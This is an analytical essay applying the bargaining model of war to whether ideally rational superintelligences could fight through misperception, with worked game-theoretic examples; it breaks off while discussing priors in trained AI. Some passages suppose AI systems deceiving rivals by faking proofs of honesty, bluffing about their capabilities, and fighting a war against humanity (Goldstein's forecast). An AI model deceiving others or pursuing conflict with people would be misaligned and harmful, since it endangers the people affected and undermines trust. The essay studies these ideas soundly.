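# Would ideally rational superintelligences ever fight through misperception?

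## The argument and the theory of war behind it

Historians often explain wars by misperception. A government overrates its own army, or underrates how much a rival will endure, and starts a war it would have avoided had it read the evidence soberly. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that reasons far better than any human on practically every subject. Some writers on AI safety argue that two superintelligences would never fight through misperception, even if their goals conflicted sharply, because each would judge its evidence correctly. The argument takes its structure from the bargaining model of war, a political science theory that treats war as a failed negotiation.

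The argument depends on distinguishing misperception from error. A misperception, in the sense used here, is a belief about a rival or a war that the believer's own evidence does not support. An error is an unlucky but well-supported estimate. For example, a forecaster who has good evidence for a 20% chance of rain has not misperceived anything if it rains.

### Why war is a puzzle

Wars are costly, yet they recur. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon sorts the usual explanations into three groups. Leaders may be irrational and neglect the costs. They may collect the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Or they may be rational, weigh the costs, and still fight. Fearon addresses only the third, and he treats each state as a single decision-maker.

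Rational war is hard to explain because fighting destroys things. Whatever settlement ends a war, both sides would have done better to reach the same settlement without fighting. An explanation therefore has to show what kept the two sides from finding a deal beforehand that both preferred, not just why war looked attractive to a leader.

Fearon gives the example of two people who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can instead go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so neither should settle for less than $30. But every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both strictly better off than fighting. The range of possible deals is $40 wide because war would cost the two of them $40 in total.

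The general version replaces the money with a stake of size 1, such as a territory, of which side A gets a share x and side B gets the rest. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Fighting also has costs, c_A for A and c_B for B, both greater than zero, so war in this model is a costly lottery. If both sides are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average payoff, war is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A prefers peace when x is above p − c_A, and B prefers peace when 1 − x is above 1 − p − c_B, which means x is below p + c_B. The bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, therefore runs from p − c_A to p + c_B.

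The width of that range is c_A + c_B, which does not depend on p. A very weak state has as much room for a deal as a strong one, though it has to accept worse terms. The costs are relative to how much each side values winning, so two states with little to gain from beating each other have large c_A and c_B even if neither expects much damage. This is one reason most pairs of states never come near a war.

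Fearon needs three assumptions for the result. First, there is a true probability that A would win, and both sides know it exists even if they cannot agree on its value. Second, neither side is risk-seeking, so neither prefers an even chance of everything or nothing to a sure half. Third, the stake divides smoothly enough that some available division falls inside the range. He thinks all three are mild, and he argues that several familiar explanations cannot account for war given this result. For example, the absence of a world government explains why nothing stops states from fighting, but not why they would choose to fight when both would do better under an available agreement.

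### When the bargaining range vanishes

The derivation so far gives both sides the same p. Suppose they disagree. Let p_A be A's estimate of its own chance of winning and p_B be B's estimate of its own chance. A now insists on a share of at least p_A − c_A. B insists on at least p_B − c_B for itself, so it will let A have at most 1 − p_B + c_B. No division satisfies both when A's minimum is above B's maximum:

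p_A − c_A > 1 − p_B + c_B

Moving the terms around gives the condition for the range to vanish:

p_A + p_B − 1 > c_A + c_B

If the two estimates were consistent with each other they would add up to one, and the left side would be zero. The left side therefore measures how far the two sides' combined confidence exceeds what is possible, and the range vanishes when this excess is larger than the combined cost of fighting. Political scientists call an excess above zero mutual optimism. A little of it is harmless. In the $100 example the costs add up to 0.4 of the stake, so the two players can be quite deluded about their chances before they run out of deals:

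| Each side's estimate of its own chance | Value of war to each | Shares for A that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $30 | $30 to $70 |
| 0.6 | $40 | $40 to $60 |
| 0.7 | $50 | $50 only |
| 0.75 | $55 | none |
| 1.0 | $80 | none |

Fearon's historical case is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, so they refused one compromise after another. At the imperial council that decided on war, the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, provided that Japan attacked at once. If we take "almost certainly" to mean 0.95, for illustration, the two estimates add up to 1.45, an excess of 0.45. The bargaining range was then empty unless the two empires' combined losses from the war would be at least 45% of what Korea and Manchuria were worth to them.

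Fearon attributes much of the gap between Russian and Japanese estimates of the odds to information that the Japanese had and the Russians lacked. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own largely untested army. Most European observers shared the Russian view. A perfectly rational Tsar with the same reports might have misjudged the odds too.

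### Three ways for rational sides to miss a deal

Fearon gives three explanations for how rational sides could still go to war when a deal is available, and he thinks the third is much weaker than the other two.

Private information, meaning facts about one side's strength or willingness to fight that the other side lacks, does not cause a war by itself. Both sides would gain by pooling what they know, because they could then find a deal. But each side also wants a good deal, so it has a reason to exaggerate. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A Russia unwilling to fight would also have blustered. A threat becomes believable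 when a bluffer would not dare to make it, as with a mobilisation that is hard to reverse, but such steps carry their own risk of war. Secrecy can also be more useful than persuasion. Japan could hardly have convinced Russia of its strength in 1904 without explaining how it planned to win, and the explanation would have spoiled the plan.

A commitment problem arises when both sides want a deal that one of them would later gain by breaking. This can happen even when they agree on all the facts. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers, each of whom would rather live in peace than fight a fair duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the model, A wins with probability p_f if it strikes first and p_s if it strikes second. A attacks if its share is less than p_f − c_A, and B attacks if A's share is more than p_s + c_B. When p_f − p_s is larger than c_A + c_B, no share prevents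 both attacks. In the $100 example, if whoever strikes first wins 75% of the time, a surprise attack is worth $55 to either player, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much.

Growth in one side's power can have the same effect. Suppose that A and B divide a stake of size 1 afresh in every period, that each values the next period at 0.9 of the present one, and that A's chance of winning a war will rise from 0.3 now to 0.6 next period and stay there. B loses 2 by fighting. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5, since winning brings the whole stake in every period, which is worth 10 in all. If B waits, A can offer it at most the entire stake now, worth 1. From the next period on, A will be strong enough to demand 0.8 every time, which leaves B with a stream worth 1.8 today and a total of at most 2.8. So B attacks, although both sides agree on every number. A would gladly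 promise to demand less once it is stronger, but B has no reason to believe the promise. Fearon points out that B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it fears a future attack by A.

The remaining explanation for war is indivisibility. If the disputed thing cannot be split, traded for something else or allotted by lottery, there may be no available settlement that both sides prefer to war. Fearon considers this explanation coherent but thinks indivisibility is rarely the real obstacle. States can pay each other, link one dispute to another or take turns. They can also use lotteries, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts.

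The political scientist Robert Powell went further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) and removed indivisibility from the list. A war over an indivisible territory gives A the territory with probability p and destroys some of its value. There is therefore always an agreement that both sides prefer to war, even if they enjoy risk: a lottery with the same odds and no destruction. But they may have no way to make the loser honour the draw. If A would win a war with probability 0.8 and the two agree to draw lots at those odds, A can still attack if it loses the draw. This raises B's chance of losing everything from 0.8 to 0.96, so B would be foolish to agree. Powell concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, which leaves two rationalist causes of war.

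Powell also gives reasons to doubt that ignorance explains most fighting. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten, and by then both sides usually have a good idea of what the other can do. Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure of his aims, and went to war in 1939 after it had become more certain of them. When rivals face a commitment problem, learning the truth about the other side can make war more likely.

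### Same information, same beliefs

None of these causes involves two rational sides drawing different conclusions from the same facts. Fearon deliberately excludes that possibility, and the argument about AI depends mostly on the step he uses to exclude it.

Fearon considers three reasons why leaders might disagree about who would win a war. They may be emotionally committed, and believe for instance that their own soldiers are braver. They may have private information. Or the world may be so complicated that competent analysts in two capitals reach different forecasts from the same reports about weapons and tactics. Fearon does not count the third reason as rational disagreement. He relies on the economist John Harsanyi, who held that two rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should have the same beliefs about its outcome. On this view, often called the Harsanyi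 doctrine, analysts who reach different forecasts from identical evidence differ in their ability to cope with a complex problem. That is bounded rationality, the rationality of an agent with limited powers of reasoning. Fully rational agents can therefore disagree only because of private information.

Private information alone does not justify sticking to an estimate either. A rational leader who knows that a rival has secrets knows that their own estimate may be wrong, and should revise it when the rival's behaviour reveals something new. For example, if the rival refuses to back down, it is probably stronger than it looked. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved a strong result in this direction, which Fearon mentions in a footnote: rational agents cannot knowingly "agree to disagree". Fearon wrote that he knew of no clear case, in any international crisis, of leaders reasoning this way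 about their chances of victory, though leaders very commonly revise their view of how willing a rival is to fight. He took this as a sign that bounded rationality may cause more of the disagreements about relative power than private information does.

That observation supports optimism about AI. If real governments disagree about their strength mostly because they reason badly, then better reasoners would avoid much of the problem, even if they kept all their secrets.

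The Harsanyi doctrine, however, is part of what Fearon calls "a strict but standard definition of rationality", not a finding from observing very intelligent agents. It assumes that a body of evidence supports only one set of probabilities, so two careful reasoners with the same evidence cannot rationally differ, even if they start from different assumptions.

### The argument applied to superintelligences

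With these pieces in place the argument can be set out in steps.

1. Fighting costs both sides something, so rivals who agree on the odds always have a settlement that both prefer to war.
2. Ideally rational agents who have the same information hold the same beliefs.
3. A superintelligence is an ideally rational agent, or very nearly one. It draws from its evidence the conclusions that the evidence supports, however complicated the question.
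4. Where a rival knows something that it does not, a superintelligence allows for its own ignorance correctly.
5. Therefore a superintelligence holds no belief about a rival or a war that its evidence does not support.
6. Therefore two superintelligences never fight through misperception. If they fight, the cause is private information, a commitment problem or an indivisible stake.

Step 5 follows almost immediately from steps 3 and 4. Without step 2, two systems could start from different assumptions, reach defensible but conflicting beliefs, and fight over the difference without either misperceiving anything. Step 1 explains why disagreement should matter.

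Step 3 is the substantive step. If "superintelligence" means an ideally rational agent, the conclusion is safe, but it is about a definition and not about any machine somebody might build. If the word means a system vastly better than people at most things, the conclusion is interesting, but step 3 needs evidence, because a machine can be much better than a human general at forecasting wars and still be overconfident about the ones it finds hard.

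People have made versions of this argument in online discussions of AI safety since at least 2017, usually with a bolder conclusion. They claim that superintelligences would eventually agree on every question of fact and differ only in what they want. The systems could then work out how a war between them would go, divide the resources in that proportion, and keep what the war would have destroyed. Proponents suggest that two systems that cannot agree on the odds could fight a small or simulated war and bind themselves to its result. A system that claims a secret advantage could submit it to a check if it were first promised a larger share should the check succeed. Two systems could also design a joint successor that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals, build it where both can watch, and gradually hand their resources over to it.

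This claim, that superintelligences would never fight at all, needs two premises that the numbered argument does not: that they can show each other everything relevant, and that they can bind themselves. Critics in the same discussions have challenged these premises. A system clever enough to prove its honesty may be clever enough to fake the proof, and nobody has shown that the ability to detect deception grows faster than the ability to deceive. Showing a rival a secret weapon may also teach the rival how to defend against it. Fearon thought that private information and commitment problems could lead even perfectly rational states to war, and intelligence does not obviously remove either. Similarly, *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict involving advanced AI, gives reasons why bargaining problems might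 persist even between superintelligent systems that do what their developers want.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same bargaining model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems of roughly human-level power, and reaches a much gloomier forecast. Goldstein argues that the two sides would be especially likely to disagree about the odds of winning. People have trouble measuring what AI systems can do, and a score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of winning a war. AI systems solve problems by methods that their developers do not understand, and behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Neither side could learn from an earlier war of this kind, because there has been none. Goldstein also points to commitment problems, since AI systems can expect to grow stronger, perhaps in sudden jumps, and humanity would know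 it.

Goldstein acknowledges a gap in the first half of this case. A war may be equally hard for both sides to predict, and two equally unsure sides can agree that the odds are about even. Uncertainty shrinks the bargaining range only if it makes their estimates diverge. Goldstein relies on three further claims to get from uncertainty to disagreement. AI systems and people may analyse the same data differently. People are likely to be overconfident, because many find it hard to imagine an AI system as an opponent at all. Each side also has a reason to bluff, and bluffing may have a larger effect than usual when AI systems' abilities are so uncertain.

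By Fearon's strict standard, overconfidence and divergent readings of the same data are bounded rationality on at least one side, while bluffing works through private information, which the numbered argument accepts as a cause of war. So Goldstein's forecast does not contradict that argument, but it does show how much the argument depends on who the opponents are. A war between two superintelligences would not involve human overconfidence. They would still lack any track record, though, and software opponents would still be hard to measure, and the two might find each other as opaque as people find them both. Goldstein thinks bargaining models become uninteresting when one side is overwhelmingly stronger, as people are when they step on an anthill, but the models would clearly apply to two superintelligences of similar strength.

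### Mistaken gambles without misperception

Even if every numbered step is true, wars that somebody will regret remain possible, as a small example shows. A and B agree that A would win a war with probability 0.5. Fighting would cost A 0.1. B's cost is private information, and A knows only that it is either 0.1 or 0.4, with equal probability. A makes one demand, and B accepts it or fights. Fearon uses this take-it-or-leave-it model for the same purpose.

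B accepts any demand up to 0.5 plus its own cost, including when it is indifferent. A low-cost B therefore accepts demands up to 0.6, and a high-cost B accepts demands up to 0.9. A's best demand is one of these two, because any demand between them carries the same risk of war as 0.9 but gives A less if B accepts.

- If A demands 0.6, B always accepts, and A gets 0.6.
- If A demands 0.9, a high-cost B accepts and A gets 0.9. A low-cost B fights, and A gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The average is 0.65.

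So A demands 0.9, and half the time there is a war. When it comes, both sides can see that it was a waste, because A and a low-cost B would both have been happier with any division that gave A between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet everything A believed was true and supported by its evidence. It put the chance of war at 50%, and this estimate was perfectly calibrated, since about half the rivals drawn from the same mixture would fight if it played the game repeatedly. The war is an error in the sense defined above, but a smarter A with the same information would make the same demand.

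The risk of war does not depend on the example's exact numbers. A should demand 0.9 whenever the chance of a high-cost rival is above 40%, because its average payoff is then higher than the sure 0.6. The risk also remains when B has more than two possible costs. If B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4, A does best to demand 0.65, and B fights 37.5% of the time. Fearon proves in his appendix that, for a broad class of beliefs about B's cost, A's best demand carries some risk of war as long as A's own cost of fighting is small enough. In the example with the spread of costs, A stops gambling only when war would cost it 0.4 or more.

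B could try to talk A out of it, but no announcement by a low-cost B would help. If A believed claims of low cost, a high-cost B would make the same claim, because A would then demand 0.6 instead of 0.9, leaving B with 0.4 instead of 0.1. Fearon shows that in this model costless announcements change neither what A demands nor how often war follows, as long as A does not choose its demands at random.

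There would be no wars if B could prove its true cost in a way that a high-cost B could not imitate, and if A promised in advance to demand only 0.5 from any rival that did so. A and a low-cost B would then each get 0.5 instead of the 0.4 that war would give them. A would still demand 0.9 from everybody else, and its average would rise from 0.65 to 0.7. The bolder version of the AI argument relies on this sort of arrangement, which works only if B can produce the proof without revealing something that would help A win.

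## Two players betting on dice: can rational rivals both expect to win?

In the gamble over B's costs, A and B agreed about who was likely to win. Many accounts of war start from a disagreement about the odds. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, whom Fearon quotes, wrote that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". A large enough disagreement leaves no deal that both sides would accept. Secrets seem to produce such disagreements easily, since each side knows its own army best, but a rational side also draws conclusions from its rival's willingness to fight.

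The political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that, under certain conditions, this inference rules out wars of mutual optimism between rational opponents. They introduce the idea with a dice game.

### The dice game

Alice and Bob each roll a fair die and look only at their own. They then simultaneously announce whether they want to bet. If both do, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, a tie pays nothing, and each player also pays a small cost c, between 0 and 1/6. If either declines, no money changes hands.

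Suppose Alice treats Bob's die as equally likely to show any number. With a 4 she would beat three numbers and lose to two, so the bet is worth 3/6 − 2/6 = 1/6 before the cost. Since c is below 1/6, a 4 looks just good enough to bet on. With a 3 she would expect to lose. So she bets with a 4, 5 or 6. If Bob reasons the same way, a quarter of all games end in a bet that both players expect to win.

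Alice has overlooked that her announcement matters only when Bob also agrees to bet, and he does not agree with every number. If he bets only on 4, 5 and 6, her 4 can at best tie, so she should decline with a 4, and so should he. Now both bet only on 5 and 6, so a 5 can at best tie, and they should decline with a 5 too. If both bet only on a 6, every bet is a tie and each player pays c for nothing. So neither player bets, whatever they roll.

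The table shows what a bet is worth to Alice, before the cost, given her number and the numbers on which Bob is willing to bet.

| Bob bets on | Alice has 4 | Alice has 5 | Alice has 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| any number | 1/6 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | −2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 5 or 6 | −1 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| 6 only | −1 | −1 | 0 |

A 5 is already a losing bet in the second row, because it breaks even before subtracting c. Fey and Ramsay remove one number at a time, which takes one more step but gives the same result.

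More simply, the betting has to stop because Alice's and Bob's winnings always add up to zero and each pays c to bet, so they lose 2c between them every time. Averaged over all the games in which they bet, at least one of them must lose. If Alice bets on a 4, she has a misperception in the sense used here, because she ignores evidence she has, namely that the bet only happens when Bob likes his own number.

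The unravelling happens only if both players are careful. If Bob naively bets whenever his die shows 4, 5 or 6 and Alice knows it, she should still bet when hers shows a 6, because her expected gain is 2/3 − c. They then bet in one game out of twelve, and Bob loses money on average.

### From dice to war

Fey and Ramsay extend the dice example to war by replacing the two numbers with a set of possible states of the world. A state specifies everything that matters, such as the quality of each army and the plans of its allies, so it also determines each side's chance of winning, its cost of fighting and the settlement that negotiations would reach. Both sides start with the same probabilities for these states, which economists call a common prior. Each side then receives private information that narrows the possibilities to a group of states it cannot tell apart.

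They make three assumptions about how a war starts. A war happens only if both sides consent. Either side can choose a settlement instead, on terms that do not depend on who asked for it. And whenever a war is about to happen, both sides know it.

Under these assumptions, war does not happen in any equilibrium, meaning any pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. To prove this, Fey and Ramsay suppose that the two sides fight in some states, and call the set of those states W.

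1. Since war is self-evident, each side can tell whether the true state is in W. The set W therefore consists of whole groups for side 1, and also of whole groups for side 2.
2. In each of its groups within W, side 1 would rather fight than settle. Its average chance of winning there is therefore at least its average share of the settlement plus its average cost of fighting.
3. Because this is true in every group, it is also true on average over the whole of W. The same goes for side 2, which uses the same prior to take the average.
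4. In every state the two chances of winning add up to one, and so do the two shares of the settlement. Adding the two sides' inequalities gives 1 ≥ 1 + the two costs of fighting, which is impossible.

The result requires few other assumptions. It holds even if the settlement is lopsided or varies with what each side privately knows, and even if negotiating costs something, as long as it costs less than war. The sides can move at the same time or one after the other. Fey and Ramsay illustrate the intuition with two countries that have a hot line. If both know they are about to fight, at least one will want to call with an offer the other would accept.

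The result also survives some bad reasoning. Suppose a leader's staff send a report whenever the world is in state a and stay silent when it is in state b. A careful leader infers from the silence that the state is b. An overworked leader may miss this, and a stubborn one may refuse to take in bad news. War remains impossible as long as each side never rules out the true state and the sets of states it considers possible are nested, meaning that if two of them overlap, one contains the other.

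Fey and Ramsay give an example of what goes wrong without nesting. There are four states, with probabilities 1/4, 3/8, 1/4 and 1/8. Country 1 would win a war in states 2 and 4, and country 2 would win in states 1 and 3. Country 2 can tell only whether the state is 4. Country 1 recognises states 2 and 4 when they occur, but in state 1 it thinks the state may be 1 or 2, and in state 3 it thinks the state may be 2 or 3. Both of those sets include state 2, but neither contains the other.

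In states 1 and 3, country 1 puts its chance of winning at 3/5. It would recognise state 2 if it were there, so it should have ruled that state out and concluded that it was certain to lose. Country 2, which knows only that the state is 1, 2 or 3, puts its own chance at 4/7. The two estimates sum to about 1.17. If fighting costs each side 0.05 of the stake, both would rather fight than split the stake evenly, and they do fight in states 1, 2 and 3. In effect, country 1 counts the favourable state 2 too often, because it still treats it as possible in states 1 and 3.

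If country 1 instead thinks in state 3 that any of the first three states is possible, its sets are nested. It still gives itself a 3/7 chance in a war that it is sure to lose, but there is no longer an equilibrium with war. In this model, then, some misperceptions are harmless, and peace does not require two perfect reasoners. The argument about superintelligences can therefore rely on a weaker assumption than its third step, which assumes ideal rationality or something very close to it.

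### Knowing that you disagree

Fey and Ramsay's proof belongs to a family of results that began with Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Aumann proved that two people with a common prior must assign an event the same probability if their probabilities are common knowledge, even if they have seen different evidence. The proof again works by averaging. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's estimate is 1/2. Then her estimate is 1/2 in every group of states that remains possible, so the event's probability across all of those states is 1/2. If Bob's estimate were commonly known to be 1/3, the event's probability across the same states would also have to be 1/3, which is a contradiction.

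In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis described how two people could reach agreement by taking turns announcing their estimates, each revising after hearing the other. If the number of possible states is finite, they agree after a finite number of announcements.

A small example shows how this can happen even when the announcements seem to contain nothing new. There are nine equally likely states. B would win a war in states 3 and 4, and A would win in the rest. A can tell only whether the state is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and B can tell only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8 or is 9. The true state is 1. A knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so it gives itself a 2/3 chance of winning. B knows that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so it gives itself a 1/2 chance. Their estimates add up to more than one.

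- A announces 2/3. It would have done the same in any state from 1 to 6, so B learns nothing that it did not know, and B's estimate stays at 1/2.
- B announces 1/2. It would have announced zero in state 5 or 6, so both now know that the state is between 1 and 4. A already knew that, and repeats 2/3.
- B can now rule out state 4. If the state were 4, A would have worked this out from B's announcement and admitted that it was sure to lose. So B lowers its own chance to 1/3, and the two estimates add up to one.

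Neither side ever described its evidence. B changed its mind because A had heard B's estimate and was not moved by it.

In the early 1980s economists proved similar results about markets, known as no-trade theorems, the best known of which is by Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey. Suppose that two traders share a prior and their only reason to trade a risky asset is that each has private information about it. Then it cannot be common knowledge that both expect to gain, because one trader's eagerness to sell gives the other a reason not to buy. These theorems compare the trade with a fixed status quo. Fey and Ramsay extend them to a choice between two uncertain outcomes, a war and a settlement.

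In Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's procedure, the players announce their estimates honestly, but two states bargaining over territory have good reasons to lie. In the example, B could have kept claiming 1/2 in the hope of a better deal. The theorems show what rational rivals would believe if their estimates became common knowledge, but not that rivals can make them common knowledge.

### Can one side keep the peace?

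In a market, anyone who dislikes a trade can decline it and keep what they have. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), the political scientists Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar object that nobody can decline a war in this way. A state that wants peace has to offer its rival at least as much as the rival expects from fighting.

They illustrate the problem with a case in which nobody is uncertain about anything. Each side would win with probability 1/2 and lose 1/4 by fighting, so war is worth 1/4 to each. The settlement would give A 4/5 and B 1/5, so B would rather fight. But under Fey and Ramsay's assumptions, A can impose the settlement on B. There is no war, but this has nothing to do with what either side believes.

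Fey and Ramsay made this assumption to isolate optimism as a cause. If one confident side can force a war on a rival that would rather settle, it is hard to see how the optimism is mutual. Slantchev and Tarar reply that the usual model, in which one side makes an offer and the other accepts it or fights, is already sufficient. They call war a mutual act in that model too, in the weaker sense that A could have avoided it by making a generous offer and B could have avoided it by accepting a stingy one.

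In their version, the private information is about strength, not the losses from fighting. Suppose B would win with probability 3/4 if it is strong and 1/4 if it is weak, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong B accepts an offer of 0.65 or more, and a weak B accepts 0.15 or more. If A offers 0.65, it keeps 0.35 for certain. If A offers 0.15, it keeps 0.85 when B is weak, but a strong B fights, which leaves A with an expected payoff of 0.15. A does better on average with the low offer whenever the chance that B is strong is below 5/7, or about 71%.

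Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic when that chance is below the threshold, and call B optimistic when B is strong. Under these definitions, war happens exactly when both sides are optimistic. Optimism makes A take a risk to get a better deal and makes B refuse that deal, but it does not make the two sides prefer war to peace.

Fey and Ramsay had anticipated this. Once B has rejected 0.15, A knows that B is strong and would rather offer 0.65 than fight, but the model does not allow a second offer. In their view, A is no longer optimistic by the time the war begins, and the war happens only because A cannot make the new offer.

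Slantchev and Tarar reply that one rejection does not necessarily end optimism. Suppose there is also a third, middling type of B, which would win half the time and accepts 0.4. A thinks B is strong with probability 0.3, middling with probability 1/3, and otherwise weak. A's best offer is still 0.15. If B rejects it, A knows that B is not weak and thinks B is strong with probability 0.47. If A could make one more offer, it would offer 0.4, and a strong B would fight. After enough rejections, A would learn B's type.

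Slantchev and Tarar also work out what happens if A can always call again. A then never has to treat a rejection as final, so it has no reason to concede. The existing division lasts forever, even when B would rather fight than live with it. They consider this result silly and blame the hot line, since an offer has force only if there is some point after which a refusal means war.

They think that private information also works differently in the two settings. A trader with good private information wants to hide it so that the other side will trade, whereas a strong state wants to reveal its strength so that its rival will concede. But a weak state wants to look strong too. When a trade requires both sides to agree, agreeing is sincere evidence of confidence, while a show of confidence in a crisis may be a bluff. So Alice can safely infer from Bob's willingness to bet that he has a high number,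 but a government learns much less from a rival's threats.

Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, objected to how Slantchev and Tarar use the word "optimism". The threshold for optimism is the point at which A starts making low offers, so an "optimistic" A makes low offers by definition. In the numerical example, an A that thinks its rival is 70% likely to be strong still counts as an optimist, although it expects to lose. More optimism also means less war, since a low offer leads to war 70% of the time when A puts the chance of a strong rival at 70%, but only 10% of the time when A puts it at 10%. Finally, a B that knows the exact odds is better described as well informed than as optimistic.

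They then give both sides private information. Suppose each country is either strong or weak and considers the other equally likely to be either. A strong country beats a weak one 90% of the time, equal countries have even odds, and war costs each side 0.05. The weak type of country 1 then puts its chance of winning at 0.3, and the strong type of country 2 puts its chance at 0.7. These estimates sum to 1, so they are compatible, yet these two types fight in every equilibrium.

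In another of Fey and Ramsay's examples, strength varies continuously and a war costs each side a tenth of the stake. Only 2% of possible pairs of rivals hold estimates so far apart that no deal could satisfy both, but many of the other pairs go to war too. They attribute these wars to signalling. A country that is slightly stronger than it might have been wants its rival to know, and it can show this only by making a demand that risks war. This is true even of countries that expect to lose.

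The dispute is partly about words, since both pairs think that private information can lead rational states into war. It can't lead to a bet in the dice game because both players must agree to the bet and either can decline without loss. Neither condition usually holds between rival powers, and greater intelligence would not change that. But these wars, like the gamble over B's costs, involve no misperception.

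### Russia and Japan in 1904

The Russo-Japanese War is a poor match for two players who both bet on high numbers, because only one side was optimistic. Russia was nearly certain it would win, while Japan put its own chances at fifty-fifty. Fearon notes that, apart from some junior officers, few in the Japanese leadership seem to have been very confident, and that the navy asked for a two-week delay to improve the odds at sea.

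The Tsar and his advisers were not eager for an Asian war, which they thought would be an expensive diversion to the wrong theatre. But they also believed that Japan would not dare attack and would have to settle for less. Their 1903 proposals were low offers like those player A makes in Slantchev and Tarar's model, and Japan, which rejected them, was stronger than Russia thought.

Fey and Ramsay's conditions did not hold. War was not self-evident to both sides on the eve of fighting, because the Russians did not expect it and the Japanese attacked before declaring it. Japan did not need Russia's consent to fight. Using a hot line would have weakened Japan's position, because the chief of staff's estimate applied only if Japan attacked immediately.

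It is less clear whether Russia misperceived anything. Russia expected that Japan would not dare to fight, which assumed that Japan shared its view of the odds, when the Japanese obviously knew things about their own army that the Russians did not. An Alice who reasoned like this would be betting on a 4. Japan's refusal to drop its demands through 1903 was also evidence of its strength, but only weak evidence, because a bluffing Japan would have done the same and the Japanese army may have been deliberately concealing its abilities. Among the European powers, the main exception was Britain, which as Japan's recent ally knew more about its capabilities and organisation. A perfect reasoner in St Petersburg would probably have been less sure of victory than the Tsar's advisers were. We cannot tell from the estimates alone whether it would have conceded enough to prevent the war.

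### Where do different beliefs come from?

Aumann's theorem, the no-trade theorems and Fey and Ramsay's result all require a common prior. In a 2004 article, *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, the political scientists Alastair Smith and Allan Stam dropped that assumption. They imagined two states watching a third party's war in which a new weapon appears. Both see what happens, but they have different ideas of how wars work, so they draw different conclusions about what the weapon would do in a war between them. Smith and Stam represented those ideas as different priors and showed that war can follow.

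Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, replied that a common prior can accommodate this story. They treat a country's theory of war as private information, acquired through its own history, training and advisers. Their counterexample has six equally likely states of the world, and A would win a war against B in states 1 and 2. The true state is 2. A and B both see the outcome of the third party's war, which shows that the state is 1, 2, 5 or 6. A's background lets it narrow the possibilities to 2 and 6, while B can narrow them only to 2, 5 and 6. A therefore gives itself a 1/2 chance of winning, while B gives itself 2/3. These chances add up to 7/6, so if fighting would cost the two of them less than a sixth of the stake in total, there is no deal that both would accept.

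Learning the same fact can make this mutual optimism worse. If both sides learn that the true state is not 6, A becomes certain of winning, because only state 2 is left for A. B still considers 2 and 5 possible and gives each side a 1/2 chance. The excess grows from 1/6 to 1/2. In a variant with different private information, A and B initially agree that A's chance is 1/3. When both learn that the state is not 3, B's estimate of A's chance rises to 1/2 while A's stays at 1/3. This gap would not cause a war, since each side now rates its own chances lower than its rival does.

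Fey and Ramsay show that rational states with a common prior can watch the same war and disagree. But the disagreement in their example would end if the two states honestly shared their estimates. If A announced its estimate of 1/2 before either state learned anything more, B would realise that A had narrowed the possibilities down to 2 and 6, and would move to 1/2 as well. If A said it was certain to win after both had ruled out 6, B would believe it immediately. Fey and Ramsay accept this, and insist that a common prior still rules out wars in which both sides knowingly take an inefficient bet against each other.

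Rational rivals can both expect to win a bet if they have different priors. Suppose Alice and Bob bet on the toss of a coin that neither has seen before. Alice's prior gives heads a 70% chance, and Bob's gives tails a 70% chance. If the stake is 1 and betting costs each of them c, each expects to gain 0.7 − 0.3 − c = 0.4 − c, so both are willing to bet at any cost below 0.4. Alice learns nothing from Bob's willingness to bet, because she already knew what he thought and why. Exchanging estimates would not change either one's mind.

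Fey and Ramsay think explaining a war by different priors is too easy, and compare it to saying that nations like to fight. They ask what a prior represents if education, culture and experience all count as information. Smith and Stam (2006) rejected this criticism in *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”*. They consider different priors useful for modeling how rational opponents who see the world differently could come to terms during a war.

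In their 2007 article, Fey and Ramsay prove that for any finite game in which the players share a prior but process their information badly, there is another game, with the same choices and expected payoffs, in which the players process their information perfectly but have different priors. The reverse is also true. They conclude that the choice between the two approaches is largely a matter of taste, and they prefer the version with a common prior because it comes with an account of why people disagree. But somebody who sees only what two rivals do could not tell whether one of them had misread its evidence or had started from a different prior, and only the misreading would be a misperception.

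### Priors in separately trained AI systems

Fey and Ramsay's question about where different priors could come from has a more concrete answer for AI systems. A neural network starts as a large set of random numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts as the network processes data. Nobody writes down a prior for the network, so the nearest equivalent is the combination of its design, its random starting weights and the training procedure, which together determine what it would conclude from any data.

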